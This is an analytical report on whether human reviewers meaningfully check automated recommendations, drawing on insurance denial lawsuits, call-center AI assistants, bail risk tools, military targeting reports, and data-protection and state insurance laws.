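The patients' lawyers also cite a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The timing is consistent with naviHealth's involvement, since it began managing this care for UnitedHealth in July 2019, but new staff and procedures arrived along with the software. UnitedHealth also says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which also provide post-acute care. The rise justifies investigating naviHealth's reviews, but it can't show how much the forecasts contributed.

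### The case by late 2026

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' legal claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the patients pursue their claims that the company had broken its contracts. The plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, so the court can examine whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without deciding who deserved more care.

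In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required the company to produce much of the evidence that could show how it reviewed medical claims. The company must hand over its policies since 2017 on reviewing stays in skilled nursing facilities, all documents that discuss nH Predict, and records of how it developed and oversaw the software. It must also produce any projections of how much it would save on post-acute care by buying naviHealth, and name the staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 members, so that the patients' lawyers have potential witnesses.

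The most important documents on targets are the evaluation, pay and discipline records of care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. If managers penalised staff for stays that ran past the forecast, these records should show it. UnitedHealth had offered evaluation records only for medical directors, but the judge found the coordinators' records directly relevant. The judge refused requests for the software's source code, its data and rules, and the discipline records of all naviHealth employees.

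UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply, but the court then extended the deadline to 29 April, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota granted a request for another short delay (*Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026).

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), also from May, gave the patients until 31 December to request class-action status and set an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed. In September, the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence, extended a deadline for the patients' experts and asked both sides to propose other changes. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September, includes no ruling on whether UnitedHealth broke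 its contracts. Patients are also suing Humana over nH Predict and Cigna over PXDX, according to Potter.

### Quotas on speed and quotas on agreement

Cigna scored physicians on how many cases they closed, whatever they decided, which made the score a quota on speed. naviHealth reportedly set a quota on agreement with the software, measured by how closely the outcome matched its forecast, regardless of how long the coordinator spent on the case.

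| | Quota on speed | Quota on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A quick override | Helps the reviewer's score | Hurts the reviewer's score |
| A slow, careful acceptance | Hurts it | Doesn't affect it |
| More time per case | Lets the reviewer check more | Leaves the penalty for disagreeing in place |

A quota on speed mainly makes reviewers miss errors. Day was willing to act on the errors she found, and she could have caught more with more time. A quota on agreement can make reviewers accept errors they have already found. In the earlier example, a correct override was worth 10 minutes to the reviewer, and a mistaken one was as bad as losing 10 minutes. If disagreeing also brings a penalty as bad as losing 8 minutes, the reviewer must be 90 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong, up from 50 percent, before overriding it is worthwhile. If the penalty reaches 10 minutes, the reviewer has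 no reason to override even when certain that the recommendation is wrong.

Managers can have good reason to watch for disagreement. A coordinator who extends nearly every stay may be wasting money and keeping people in nursing homes who would rather be at home. Virginia's 15 percent guideline for pretrial officers also limits disagreement, but it leaves far more room than a 1 percent margin. A manager could instead read the files of coordinators who disagree unusually often and penalise only unjustified extensions.

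A strict quota on agreement also makes the forecast harder to test. If coordinators arrange for patients to leave on about day 17 because the software predicted 17 days, the prediction will look accurate in the records. To find out whether the stay was too short, naviHealth would have to track what happened to patients afterward, such as falls at home or returns to hospital, or let some coordinators decide without a target and compare the results.

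## What do handle-time targets do in call centers?

Call centers used handle time, the measure in Cigna's spreadsheets, long before software began writing for the people who answer the calls, whom the industry calls agents. The clock covers the agent's conversation with the customer, any time the customer spends on hold, and the after-call work, such as writing notes and choosing a category for the problem:

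average handle time = (talk time + hold time + after-call work) ÷ number of calls

Managers need the average handle time to decide how many people to schedule. If 100 calls an hour take six minutes each, ten agents have to work without a pause. At five minutes each, nine would be enough. Since shorter calls save money, managers often turn the average into a target for each agent, including those who happen to get harder calls.

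The notes are usually the easiest part to shorten, because the length of the conversation depends partly on the customer. With a six-minute target, a conversation of 5 minutes 10 seconds and a 30-second hold leave 20 seconds for the notes. Webex's *What is average handling time (AHT)?*, a guide from a seller of call-center software, warns that leaving out after-call work makes the average artificially low. Leaving it out would also reduce the pressure to rush the notes, but agents could then make their calls look shorter by postponing other work until the customer had hung up.

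### How agents met their targets before AI

In *An assembly line in the head*, Taylor and Bain (1999) described Scottish call centers where the next customer is already waiting when an agent finishes a call, so agents feel the pace even when no supervisor is nearby. Bain and Taylor (2000), in *Entrapped by the ‘electronic panopticon’?*, rejected the idea that monitoring gave managers complete control, since workers at a telecoms call center found ways to resist it. In *Work organization, control and the experience of work in call centres*, Taylor, Mulvey and colleagues compared nine types of work in two call centers and warned against treating them all as the same. A handle-time target may therefore matter much more to one team than to another.

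Some agents shorten calls by hanging up on customers. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (2005), by Lawrence Brown and colleagues, describes a cluster of calls lasting less than ten seconds at an Israeli bank, where agents had been hanging up to get extra rest. The paper says such behavior often comes from incentives that put too much weight on short calls. Transferring a difficult call also reduces the agent's own handle time, but the customer has to start again with someone else.

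A script saves time because agents don't have to work out what to say, but they may also have to follow it. Woodcock (2015), who took a job in a British sales call center for a doctoral thesis, described agents working from a script while supervisors checked recordings. Software can now do some of that checking. In a statement to the US Senate for the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, Salaam said newer AI tools are claimed to measure how closely agents follow the script, coach them during the call and alert managers.

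In The Korea Times' *What AI overtaking jobs looks like*, a bank employee with 20 years' experience says that managers open the transcript when a call runs long. Sometimes they listen in and message the agent about what not to say. The newspaper also obtained a message in which a manager set a target for calls per hour.

Habits like hanging up early suggest that agents given an automated recommendation may accept it by default, because accepting it is another way to finish sooner and managers can measure speed more easily than accuracy. This evidence is indirect, since agents who hang up early have no recommendation to accept.

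### Where agents approve what software writes

At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an automated assistant suggests to the agent what the customer's problem is and how to solve it. The agent can send the suggestion with one click, copy and edit it, or ignore it and type a reply. More than half of the suggestions concern refunds and about a tenth concern shipping fees, so an agent who clicks carelessly could tell a customer that they don't qualify for money they are owed.

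In another Alibaba system, AI handles some chats itself and people step in when needed. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment with 647 workers and 680,676 chats, in which this arrangement made service faster without materially changing its quality. Workers presumably approve the AI's handling of a chat by not stepping in, so a worker who reads along and agrees could leave the same record as one who is busy elsewhere.

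Many agents also approve automatic summaries. Webex tells agents to review a summary before they transfer a call, and to edit it if required. Level AI, which sells similar software, promises to greatly shorten after-call work that used to take three to five minutes, because the agent "reviews and confirms in 20 to 30 seconds". At 240 words a minute, reading a 100-word summary takes 25 seconds. The agent would have to check it from memory, because a ten-minute conversation can easily run to 1,500 words, too many to read in the time left.

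### *Generative AI at Work*

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is the best-known study of suggested replies. It covers 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat. Their company introduced the reply-suggesting software gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. With the software, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

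On average, agents followed about 38 percent of the suggestions, including cases where they typed something very similar themselves. Agents who followed more suggestions at first had larger productivity gains, ranging from about 10 percent in the fifth who followed the fewest to about 25 percent in the fifth who followed the most.

These figures can't separate useful agreement from unchecked agreement, because they don't show how often agents followed suggestions that were wrong.

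The study found little average change in customer satisfaction or in the share of problems resolved, so any harm from unread replies was either small or offset by better replies elsewhere. When the software went down, agents who had used it for a while kept some of their gains, which suggests that they had read and learned from at least some of the suggestions. But the study didn't vary agents' time targets, so it can't show whether tighter targets would have led agents to read less.

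### What Alibaba's records add

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether agents accept bad suggestions. In a four-week experiment in early 2024, about half of 5,940 Alibaba agents with less than a year's experience were randomly given an AI assistant. It cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9 percent and the length of the whole chat by 1.1 percent. Customers' ratings rose slightly, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

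Agents with the assistant used its suggestions in 21.5 percent of chats and sent a suggestion unedited in about four-fifths of those chats. Unedited use grew over the four weeks, while edited use stayed about level. Agents may have learned that the suggestions were good or started reading them less carefully.

At the end of each chat, agents had to record the problem's category, such as refund or repair. Ni and colleagues compared this category with the one implied by the AI's suggestion. The table shows how often agents used the suggestion in each case.

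| Agents' earlier customer ratings | AI's category matched the agent's | AI's category didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| Highest fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% |

A mismatch isn't always a mistake, so agents may have cared more about whether the AI had understood the problem than they first appeared to. The researchers inferred the AI's category from keywords and counted a suggestion as a mismatch if they couldn't identify a category. They also counted "How may I help you?" as a mismatch unless it was the customer's first contact, though an agent can send that harmlessly. The comparison can also miss real mistakes, because if an agent accepted a wrong diagnosis and then recorded the same category, the suggestion would count as a match.

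The evidence on workload is also mixed. In an anonymous survey five months later, 66.9 percent of 834 agents said they tended to follow the assistant at peak times or under a heavy workload, while 8.8 percent said they did so when work was light. But in the experiment, agents used suggestions slightly less when they had more chats open, by about 0.6 percentage points per extra chat. The number of open chats is a crude measure of workload, since some chats can take much more effort than others. Agents may also have misjudged their own habits in the survey.

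The assistant made service worse for customers of the highest-rated agents. These agents' ratings fell by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem. They used suggestions less than half as often as the lowest-rated agents, and Ni and colleagues found little sign that they relied on bad ones. When they used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and answered more slowly, which seems to explain the worse service better than default approval does.

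### Who corrects an automatic summary?

At Airbnb, software writes case notes during the conversation and agents can edit them. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that these notes cut agents' working time per case by 3 percent, and by up to 9 percent in cases involving three or more agents. The share of time agents spent writing notes fell from 10 percent to 3 percent.

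Even if approved unread, the software's notes could still be a better record than the notes agents used to write. When people checked English notes against the original conversations, the software's notes scored 0.92 out of 1 for truthfulness and the agents' notes scored 0.80.

Mistakes in the notes are hard to spot, even for people whose only task is finding them. Airbnb asked annotators to check 522 automatic summaries against the conversations, and an expert auditor then provided the correct answers. The published accuracy figures imply that about 25 summaries contained something untrue and that the annotators caught fewer than half of them. An agent with 20 seconds has much less time than the annotators but has just taken part in the conversation, so it isn't clear who would do better.

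Airbnb also uses agents' edits to improve the software. If agents are too rushed to correct a mistake, it stays in the notes the software builds on, and the developers have no edit to learn from. Wu and colleagues don't report how often agents edited the notes or how many mistakes they missed.

*Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of what correcting involves. The researchers, some of whom work for the Chinese power company they studied, spent a week at its call center and interviewed 13 agents. The company's software transcribes each call and fills in parts of the record. A team leader said that if agents simply accepted the default, "there will be many errors." The software also uses the address to choose the local power supply unit, so a wrong address can send the job to the wrong place.

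The same team leader said that trimming the software's wordy draft could take longer than typing a new one. Correcting an address took several steps in a window that kept reappearing. Agents said they made these corrections anyway, so an awkward form doesn't always lead people to approve by default. But the study doesn't report a handle-time target or how many errors remained.

The union CWA says that in its 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 call-center members, most felt that AI tools had sped up their work. In late 2025, the Federation of Korean Trade Unions surveyed 168 workers, some of them at call centers without AI. *S. Korea: Study finds AI introduction has worsened conditions* (Lee, 2026) reports that 60.8 percent said AI had made conditions worse. The original headline quoted a worker as saying, "now we spend an extra hour after shifts just on post-call processing". If that hour includes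 correcting records, some agents may be meeting their targets by checking records in their own time. The published summary doesn't describe the processing, and neither survey seems to have measured how many errors agents let through.

From around 2022, Korean financial institutions told agents to save AI-generated transcripts of their calls and correct the spelling and grammar. Some also offered incentives based on the number of transcripts saved, so an agent earned nothing extra for spending more time looking for mistakes.

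The remaining calls have become harder. An agent at Hana Bank told The Korea Times that she used to take about 200 calls a day and now takes 120 to 130, each two to three times as long. Even at twice the length, 125 calls take 25 percent more time than 200 did before. If managers keep the old target for calls per hour, agents will have to save time somewhere, most obviously on the write-up.

### The missing experiment

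The evidence that handle-time targets cause default approval in call centers is indirect. In these studies, agents cut corners to save time, often send suggestions unedited, and say they follow AI more when they are busy. But none of the studies changed the target and counted how many wrong replies or summaries agents then accepted.

A company could do this fairly cheaply. It could randomly give half of a group of agents eight minutes per call and keep the rest at six, then plant mistakes in 5 percent of their automatic summaries, such as a wrong refund amount or a missing promise to call back. An agent who takes 40 calls a day would see about two planted mistakes daily, or 20 in two working weeks. The software could restore the correct text as soon as the agent confirmed the summary, so the mistakes wouldn't affect customers.

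The main result would be the share of planted mistakes that agents correct. Suppose agents correct 50 percent with six minutes and 60 percent with eight. About 56 agents in each group would give the company an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, if results for the same agent are moderately similar (a correlation of 0.1).

The company should also record how long agents keep each summary open and how often they change correct ones. Agents with eight minutes might spend the extra time talking to customers, so a third group could keep the six-minute target for the call but have no limit on the write-up. If that group corrected no more mistakes than the others, misplaced trust or an awkward editing window would be a more likely cause of uncorrected mistakes than the target. The company would probably have to warn agents that some summaries contained deliberate mistakes, which could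 make every agent check more carefully than usual.

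## What do seconds per case and override rates prove?

Few organisations run experiments like that, so outsiders usually judge a review process by its average time per case and its override rate. A very short average time can prove that reviewers skipped a check. A low override rate proves much less, because careful and careless reviewers can both produce one.

### What an average time can rule out

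The average time per case is the recorded time divided by the number of decisions, and either number can be wrong. The system may record only the time between the case appearing on the screen and the reviewer's click, which leaves out anything the reviewer read or discussed beforehand. The Douglas County child-welfare teams had their main discussion before they opened the risk score, so a log of the time after they opened it would have missed most of their work. The recorded time may also include the reviewer's lunch break. If the reviewer signs in batches, one signature can count as fifty decisions.

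Cigna's physicians spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 batch denials, or 100 hours in all. At that average, a batch of 50 claims would take a minute, but a former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds. Both figures can be right, because a few long reviews can raise an average. If one physician had spent four minutes on each of 1,000 claims, that would have used almost 67 of the 100 hours and left about 0.4 seconds for each of the other 299,000.

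But the average also limits how many long reviews there can have been:

largest possible share of cases that took at least t seconds = average time ÷ t

At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the physicians could have spent four minutes on at most 0.5 percent of the claims, or 1,500. If opening a file and glancing through it takes 30 seconds, they could have done that for at most 4 percent.

Alan Muney, whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. For Cigna's prior authorizations, by contrast, nurses read the files first. Cigna disputes that its physicians rejected claims without examining them, but if the recorded times are right, the physicians can't have opened the files for the vast majority of these claims.

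Longer averages are harder to interpret. A moderator who averages 19.2 seconds per item could spend a full minute on a quarter of the items and still have 5.6 seconds for each of the others. That might be enough if most of the others were obvious spam.

Reviewers can also spend plenty of time on the wrong checks, and a time log would still record that time as review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

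### One override rate, three different reviewers

The override rate depends on three things:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the share of those errors that reviewers fix, and f is the share of correct recommendations that they change. The table shows three offices that each handle 10,000 recommendations and override 50 of them, a rate of 0.5 percent.

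| | Wrong recommendations | Errors corrected | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, perfect reviewer | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Poor system, reviewer catches one error in twenty | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Good system, reviewer overrides at random | 50 | About 0 | About 100 |

An investigator who knows only the override rate can't tell these offices apart. If the system's error rate is also known, dividing the override rate by the error rate gives the largest share of errors that reviewers could have corrected. For example, if a tenth of the Polish job-seekers' profiles were wrong, counsellors who changed 0.58 percent of the profiles corrected at most 6 percent of the errors.

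*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to write, defend and test software, proposes comparing an operator's override rate with the machine's error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. That is a good rule if the operator has handled enough cases. If the system errs once in 1,000 cases, even a perfect reviewer has a 61 percent chance of finding nothing to override in 500 cases. If it errs once in 100, the chance is below 1 percent.

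A high override rate isn't always a good sign either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns. If a system is wrong 2 percent of the time and reviewers change 10 percent of its recommendations, at least four out of five changes are mistakes. The federal probation officers who made risk predictions worse changed 10.6 percent of them.

### How to tell the reviewers apart

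One method is a blind second review, in which another person decides a random sample of approved cases without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. A sample of 50 approvals would contain no errors in the first office in the table and about five in the second, where the chance of a sample with no errors is less than 1 percent.

The sample has to come from the approvals, because an auditor who checked only the overrides in those two offices would find every one correct. The second reviewer also needs the full file and enough time, and without them may repeat the first reviewer's mistakes.

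Planted errors measure d directly, because whoever planted them knows how many there are. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, all the systems caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

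People may have the same trouble noticing that a page is missing from a patient's file. If so, a test that used only obvious mistakes would make reviewers look better than they are. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms, and a reviewer who objected to everything would have caught all 100 errors.

Comparing override rates before and after a change in workload can also help. If reviewers already catch every error, an extra minute per case should leave the override rate about the same. But if the second office's reviewers catch only one error in twenty because they lack time, and the extra minute lets them catch three, the override rate triples to 1.5 percent. The studies of promoted patent examiners used this kind of comparison, although those examiners had no automated recommendations to override.

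If reviewers get an extra minute per case and the override rate stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because reviewers who trust the software too much may not use the added time. If the rate rises, reviewers could be making more mistaken overrides as well as catching more errors. Blind second reviews of some cases from before and after the change would show whether the additional overrides were correct.

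### Agreeing with a recommendation the judge hasn't seen

People who agree with software might have reached the same decision without it. Researchers can find out how often by hiding the recommendation in some cases.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* A risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores an arrested person using age and criminal history. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without depositing money. The researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge saw the recommendation.

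| | Judge didn't see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the tool's | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in court, reports that judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time. But the table in the trial behind that figure gives 70 percent as the agreement rate when the judge had not seen the recommendations. Showing them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

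This agreement is less surprising than it sounds, because the judge and the tool often had access to the same criminal record and both favoured signature bonds. A judge who ordered cash bail just as often, but for people picked at random, would still have agreed with the tool in about 57 percent of the hearings.

The judge overrode about a quarter of the recommendations they saw, which hardly looks like default approval. It is harder to tell whether those overrides were right. If the judge orders cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond, so the researchers couldn't just count the tool's errors. Random assignment let them compare error rates anyway. They found that seeing the recommendations didn't change the judge's error rate, and that the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need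 it.

Judges with similar override rates can also differ in skill. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations. The better judges responded to signs such as violent charges, while the worse ones more often jailed defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicted little about how those defendants would behave.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in this research that judges rely too much on the tools, and in one Virginia study the tool's influence shrank over time. But the Dane County trial didn't vary the length of the hearings, so it can't show what the judge would have done under a quota.

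### Why successful appeals mislead

When nobody has checked a sample of decisions, critics often cite the share of appeals that succeed. If few people appeal, as in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, this share is weak evidence about the other decisions. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, 500 patients appeal and 400 of them win, a success rate of 80 percent. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 4 percent, if the 9,500 unappealed denials were all right, to 99 percent, if they were all wrong.

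UnitedHealth's patients allege that 0.2 percent of patients appeal denials and that 90 percent of those who appeal win. If so, the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent, an even wider range.

Who appeals can matter more than how many denials are wrong. Imagine two insurers that each deny 10,000 claims and always decide appeals correctly:

| | First insurer | Second insurer |
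|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 100 | 40 |
| Appeals against correct denials | 45 | 60 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 69% | 40% |

The second insurer makes four times as many mistakes but looks better, because few of the people it wrongly refuses file an appeal. The bill may be too small to be worth the trouble. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds that people may not know how to object or may fear that objecting will hurt them. It recommends looking at how accessible the objection procedure is and how long it takes, as well as the number of objections.

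Ron Howrigon, the former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that it made financial sense for an insurer to deny claims and "see which ones come back on appeal." An insurer that did this would pay for wrongly denied claims only when patients contested them, and would keep the savings from the rest.

Appeals can also go wrong, as Nick van Terheyden's first appeal over his blood test did. Some appeals succeed because the patient sends a document the first reviewer never had, so a reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer was careless. People rarely appeal mistakes in their favour, so appeals can't show how often a system wrongly approves payment or leaves an abusive post online. A blind review of cases that nobody appealed would avoid most of these problems.

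### Twenty seconds per target

The most disputed figure for review time comes from the war in Gaza. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a program of that name. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and potential targets for air strikes. One said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

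Another report on the interviews, *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, quotes an officer who handled "dozens" of targets a day at that speed and felt they had "zero added-value as a human." Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so the number of targets alone doesn't explain the haste, though a heavy load of other work might.

An officer quoted by Ynet, an Israeli news site, said there was pressure to produce more targets. But Abraham's sources also said that early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. An officer with that permission might have spent only 20 seconds on a case even on a quiet day.

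Lavender's reported error rate came from a random sample, not from overrides. According to Ynet, the intelligence unit checked the sample and concluded that the program was right 90 percent of the time. Officers who caught every error would therefore have rejected about one target in ten. Officers who checked only that the target was male would have caught only the women marked by mistake. If women made up 5 percent of the errors, a number I made up for illustration, those officers would have rejected 0.5 percent of all targets, the same rate as the second office in the table of override rates. I know of no published figure for how many targets officers rejected.

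The army disputes this account. In a statement reproduced in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Officers could have broken these directives, so that part of the statement is compatible with what they told Abraham. But the two sides contradict each other on whether the software identified suspects.

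The argument resumed in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary about Israeli targeting. The Israeli army (IDF) rejected the film's allegations and said that nobody could verify its anonymous testimony. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the IDF again denied letting AI select targets in October.

i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) reports one of the army's objections to the 20-second figure. A military official said that targeting has seven stages and that the people in the film had worked only in the first. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) had already asked whether analysts vetted the targets further after the short check. If they did, 20 seconds understates the time spent reviewing each target.

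Whether those later stages could catch a mistaken target depends on what they examined. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that one of Abraham's own sources said strikes remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage." That examination estimates the harm to bystanders, so even a long one may not reveal that the target is the wrong person.

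*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the army's systems. The most useful records would show how many targets analysts removed at each stage and why.

### When is human involvement meaningful in law?

In Europe, these figures can help decide whether a company has broken the law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click to approve every decision. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities therefore requires a reviewer who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

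The guidance sets no minimum time or override rate, but a time record can still be strong evidence. An insurer averaging 1.2 seconds per claim would find it very hard to argue that its reviewers had considered all the relevant data. An insurer averaging ten minutes would still have to show what its reviewers did in that time.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court decided that Uber hadn't shown the employees' role to be much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber hadn't explained the employees' qualifications. The ruling didn't set a threshold for seconds per case or override rates. A company in Uber's position could use time logs to support its claim of human review, but a blind review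 of past closures would be better evidence.

Ola, another ride-hailing company, lost part of a related case in 2021. The lower court found that Ola's software deducted money from drivers' pay for trips it classed as invalid, without any human involvement, so there was no review to measure.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. The court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A very high agreement rate makes it more likely that a bank relies on the score this heavily, but doesn't prove it. The bank might have refused the same people without the score, much as the Dane County judge's decisions often matched recommendations the judge hadn't seen. The bank could test this by having staff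 decide some applications before they see the score.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. The Act also lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

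Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, written before the Act, warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't show that they really assessed its output. The second condition protects a careful reviewer of an accurate system, who will also agree nearly every time. A minimum override rate would be a much worse test, because reviewers could meet it by changing a few decisions at random.

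## Do laws requiring a clinician to review each denial secure a real review?

American rules on medical claims are more specific than European ones about who has to decide. A clinician usually has to review a case before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, and some rules list what the clinician must consider. But none of the main rules limits how many cases a clinician handles, sets a minimum time per case or requires a record of the time spent. The rules make a careless denial easier to challenge, but they don't ensure that the reviewer has enough time for a careful review.

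### What the rules require

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to base their decisions on the patient's medical history, the treating physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. If a plan expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review the case first.

In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explained how this applies to software. A plan may use an algorithm to help make decisions, but it can't rely on one that decides from a larger data set instead of the patient's own circumstances. It also can't end nursing-home care based only on a predicted length of stay, the kind of forecast at issue in the Lokken case, without first reassessing the patient. CMS proposed further rules on AI later that year but left them out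 of the final version in April 2025.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

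Other states followed:

| Law | In force | Who decides a denial | Rules on software and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025, for plans issued or renewed from January 2026 | People working under a physician's direction | Software may not make a denial "wholly or partly"; the state may audit its use at any time |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | A physician, or a panel that includes one | Software may not deny care and must use the patient's own clinical information; insurers must check its performance every quarter |
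| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | Usually a physician | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial; insurers must disclose that they use it |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director | The director must review each case individually, use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

Small differences in wording could change what these laws prohibit. In Nebraska, an insurer could argue that AI wasn't the sole basis for a denial because a physician also looked at the file, however briefly. Texas's "wholly or partly" wording might prohibit even a denial that software drafts and a physician signs. Arizona's law covers recommendations from people as well as software. A rule about AI alone wouldn't cover "click and close," which Cigna's former medical directors described as accepting what a nurse had written.

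All these rules largely allow software to approve care without human review. One sentence in California's law could be read to require a clinician for every decision on medical necessity, but the law explicitly bars software only from denying, delaying or modifying care. Automatic approval can give reviewers more time per case. If software approves 62 of every 100 requests, the same clinicians have about 2.6 times as long for each of the other 38. But an insurer could also employ fewer clinicians.

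### Why the quota survives

In the earlier example, a Cigna medical director could meet her daily target by giving 56 patients a full review and 28 others one minute each. All 84 decisions would carry a licensed physician's signature, and the insurer's records might not show which 28 patients got almost no review.

The 28 hurried reviews would probably break a rule that requires the director to consider the patient's history. But the insurer would break the rule in individual cases, out of sight, and the quota that causes the problem is legal.

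Some rules add to the time pressure on reviewers. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had seven days instead of fourteen to decide a standard prior authorization request. Patients benefit from quicker answers. A plan with enough staff can meet the deadline without rushing its reviewers, but one that has a backlog and cannot add staff has to shorten its reviews or approve more requests automatically.

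Outside Medicare, federal rules bar most employer plans and insurers from basing a reviewer's pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely that person is to support denials. This should rule out bonuses for denying claims but not for closing them quickly, even where denying is quicker.

### Where state laws stop

State laws requiring clinician review don't protect everyone in the state. Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits, states can regulate insurance companies but not employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves. More than half of Americans with health coverage through a job are in these self-funded plans. Federal rules require the plans to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a denial based on medical judgment, but not before the first denial. States also have little power to regulate Medicare.

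The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws more broadly. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and in May 2026 Congress was still considering AI legislation, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF. Arizona's law may be safer from challenge than most because it regulates what a medical director does and doesn't single out AI.

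### A physician who can be held responsible

Even without a limit on caseloads, naming a responsible physician has some value. In the 1990s, a medical director at an Arizona insurer refused to authorise gallbladder surgery that the patient's doctors had recommended. The state medical board took up a complaint against the director, who argued that the board had no power over insurance decisions. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court sided with the board because the director had made a medical decision. The risk of losing a licence gives a physician, unlike software, a reason to refuse an impossible quota.

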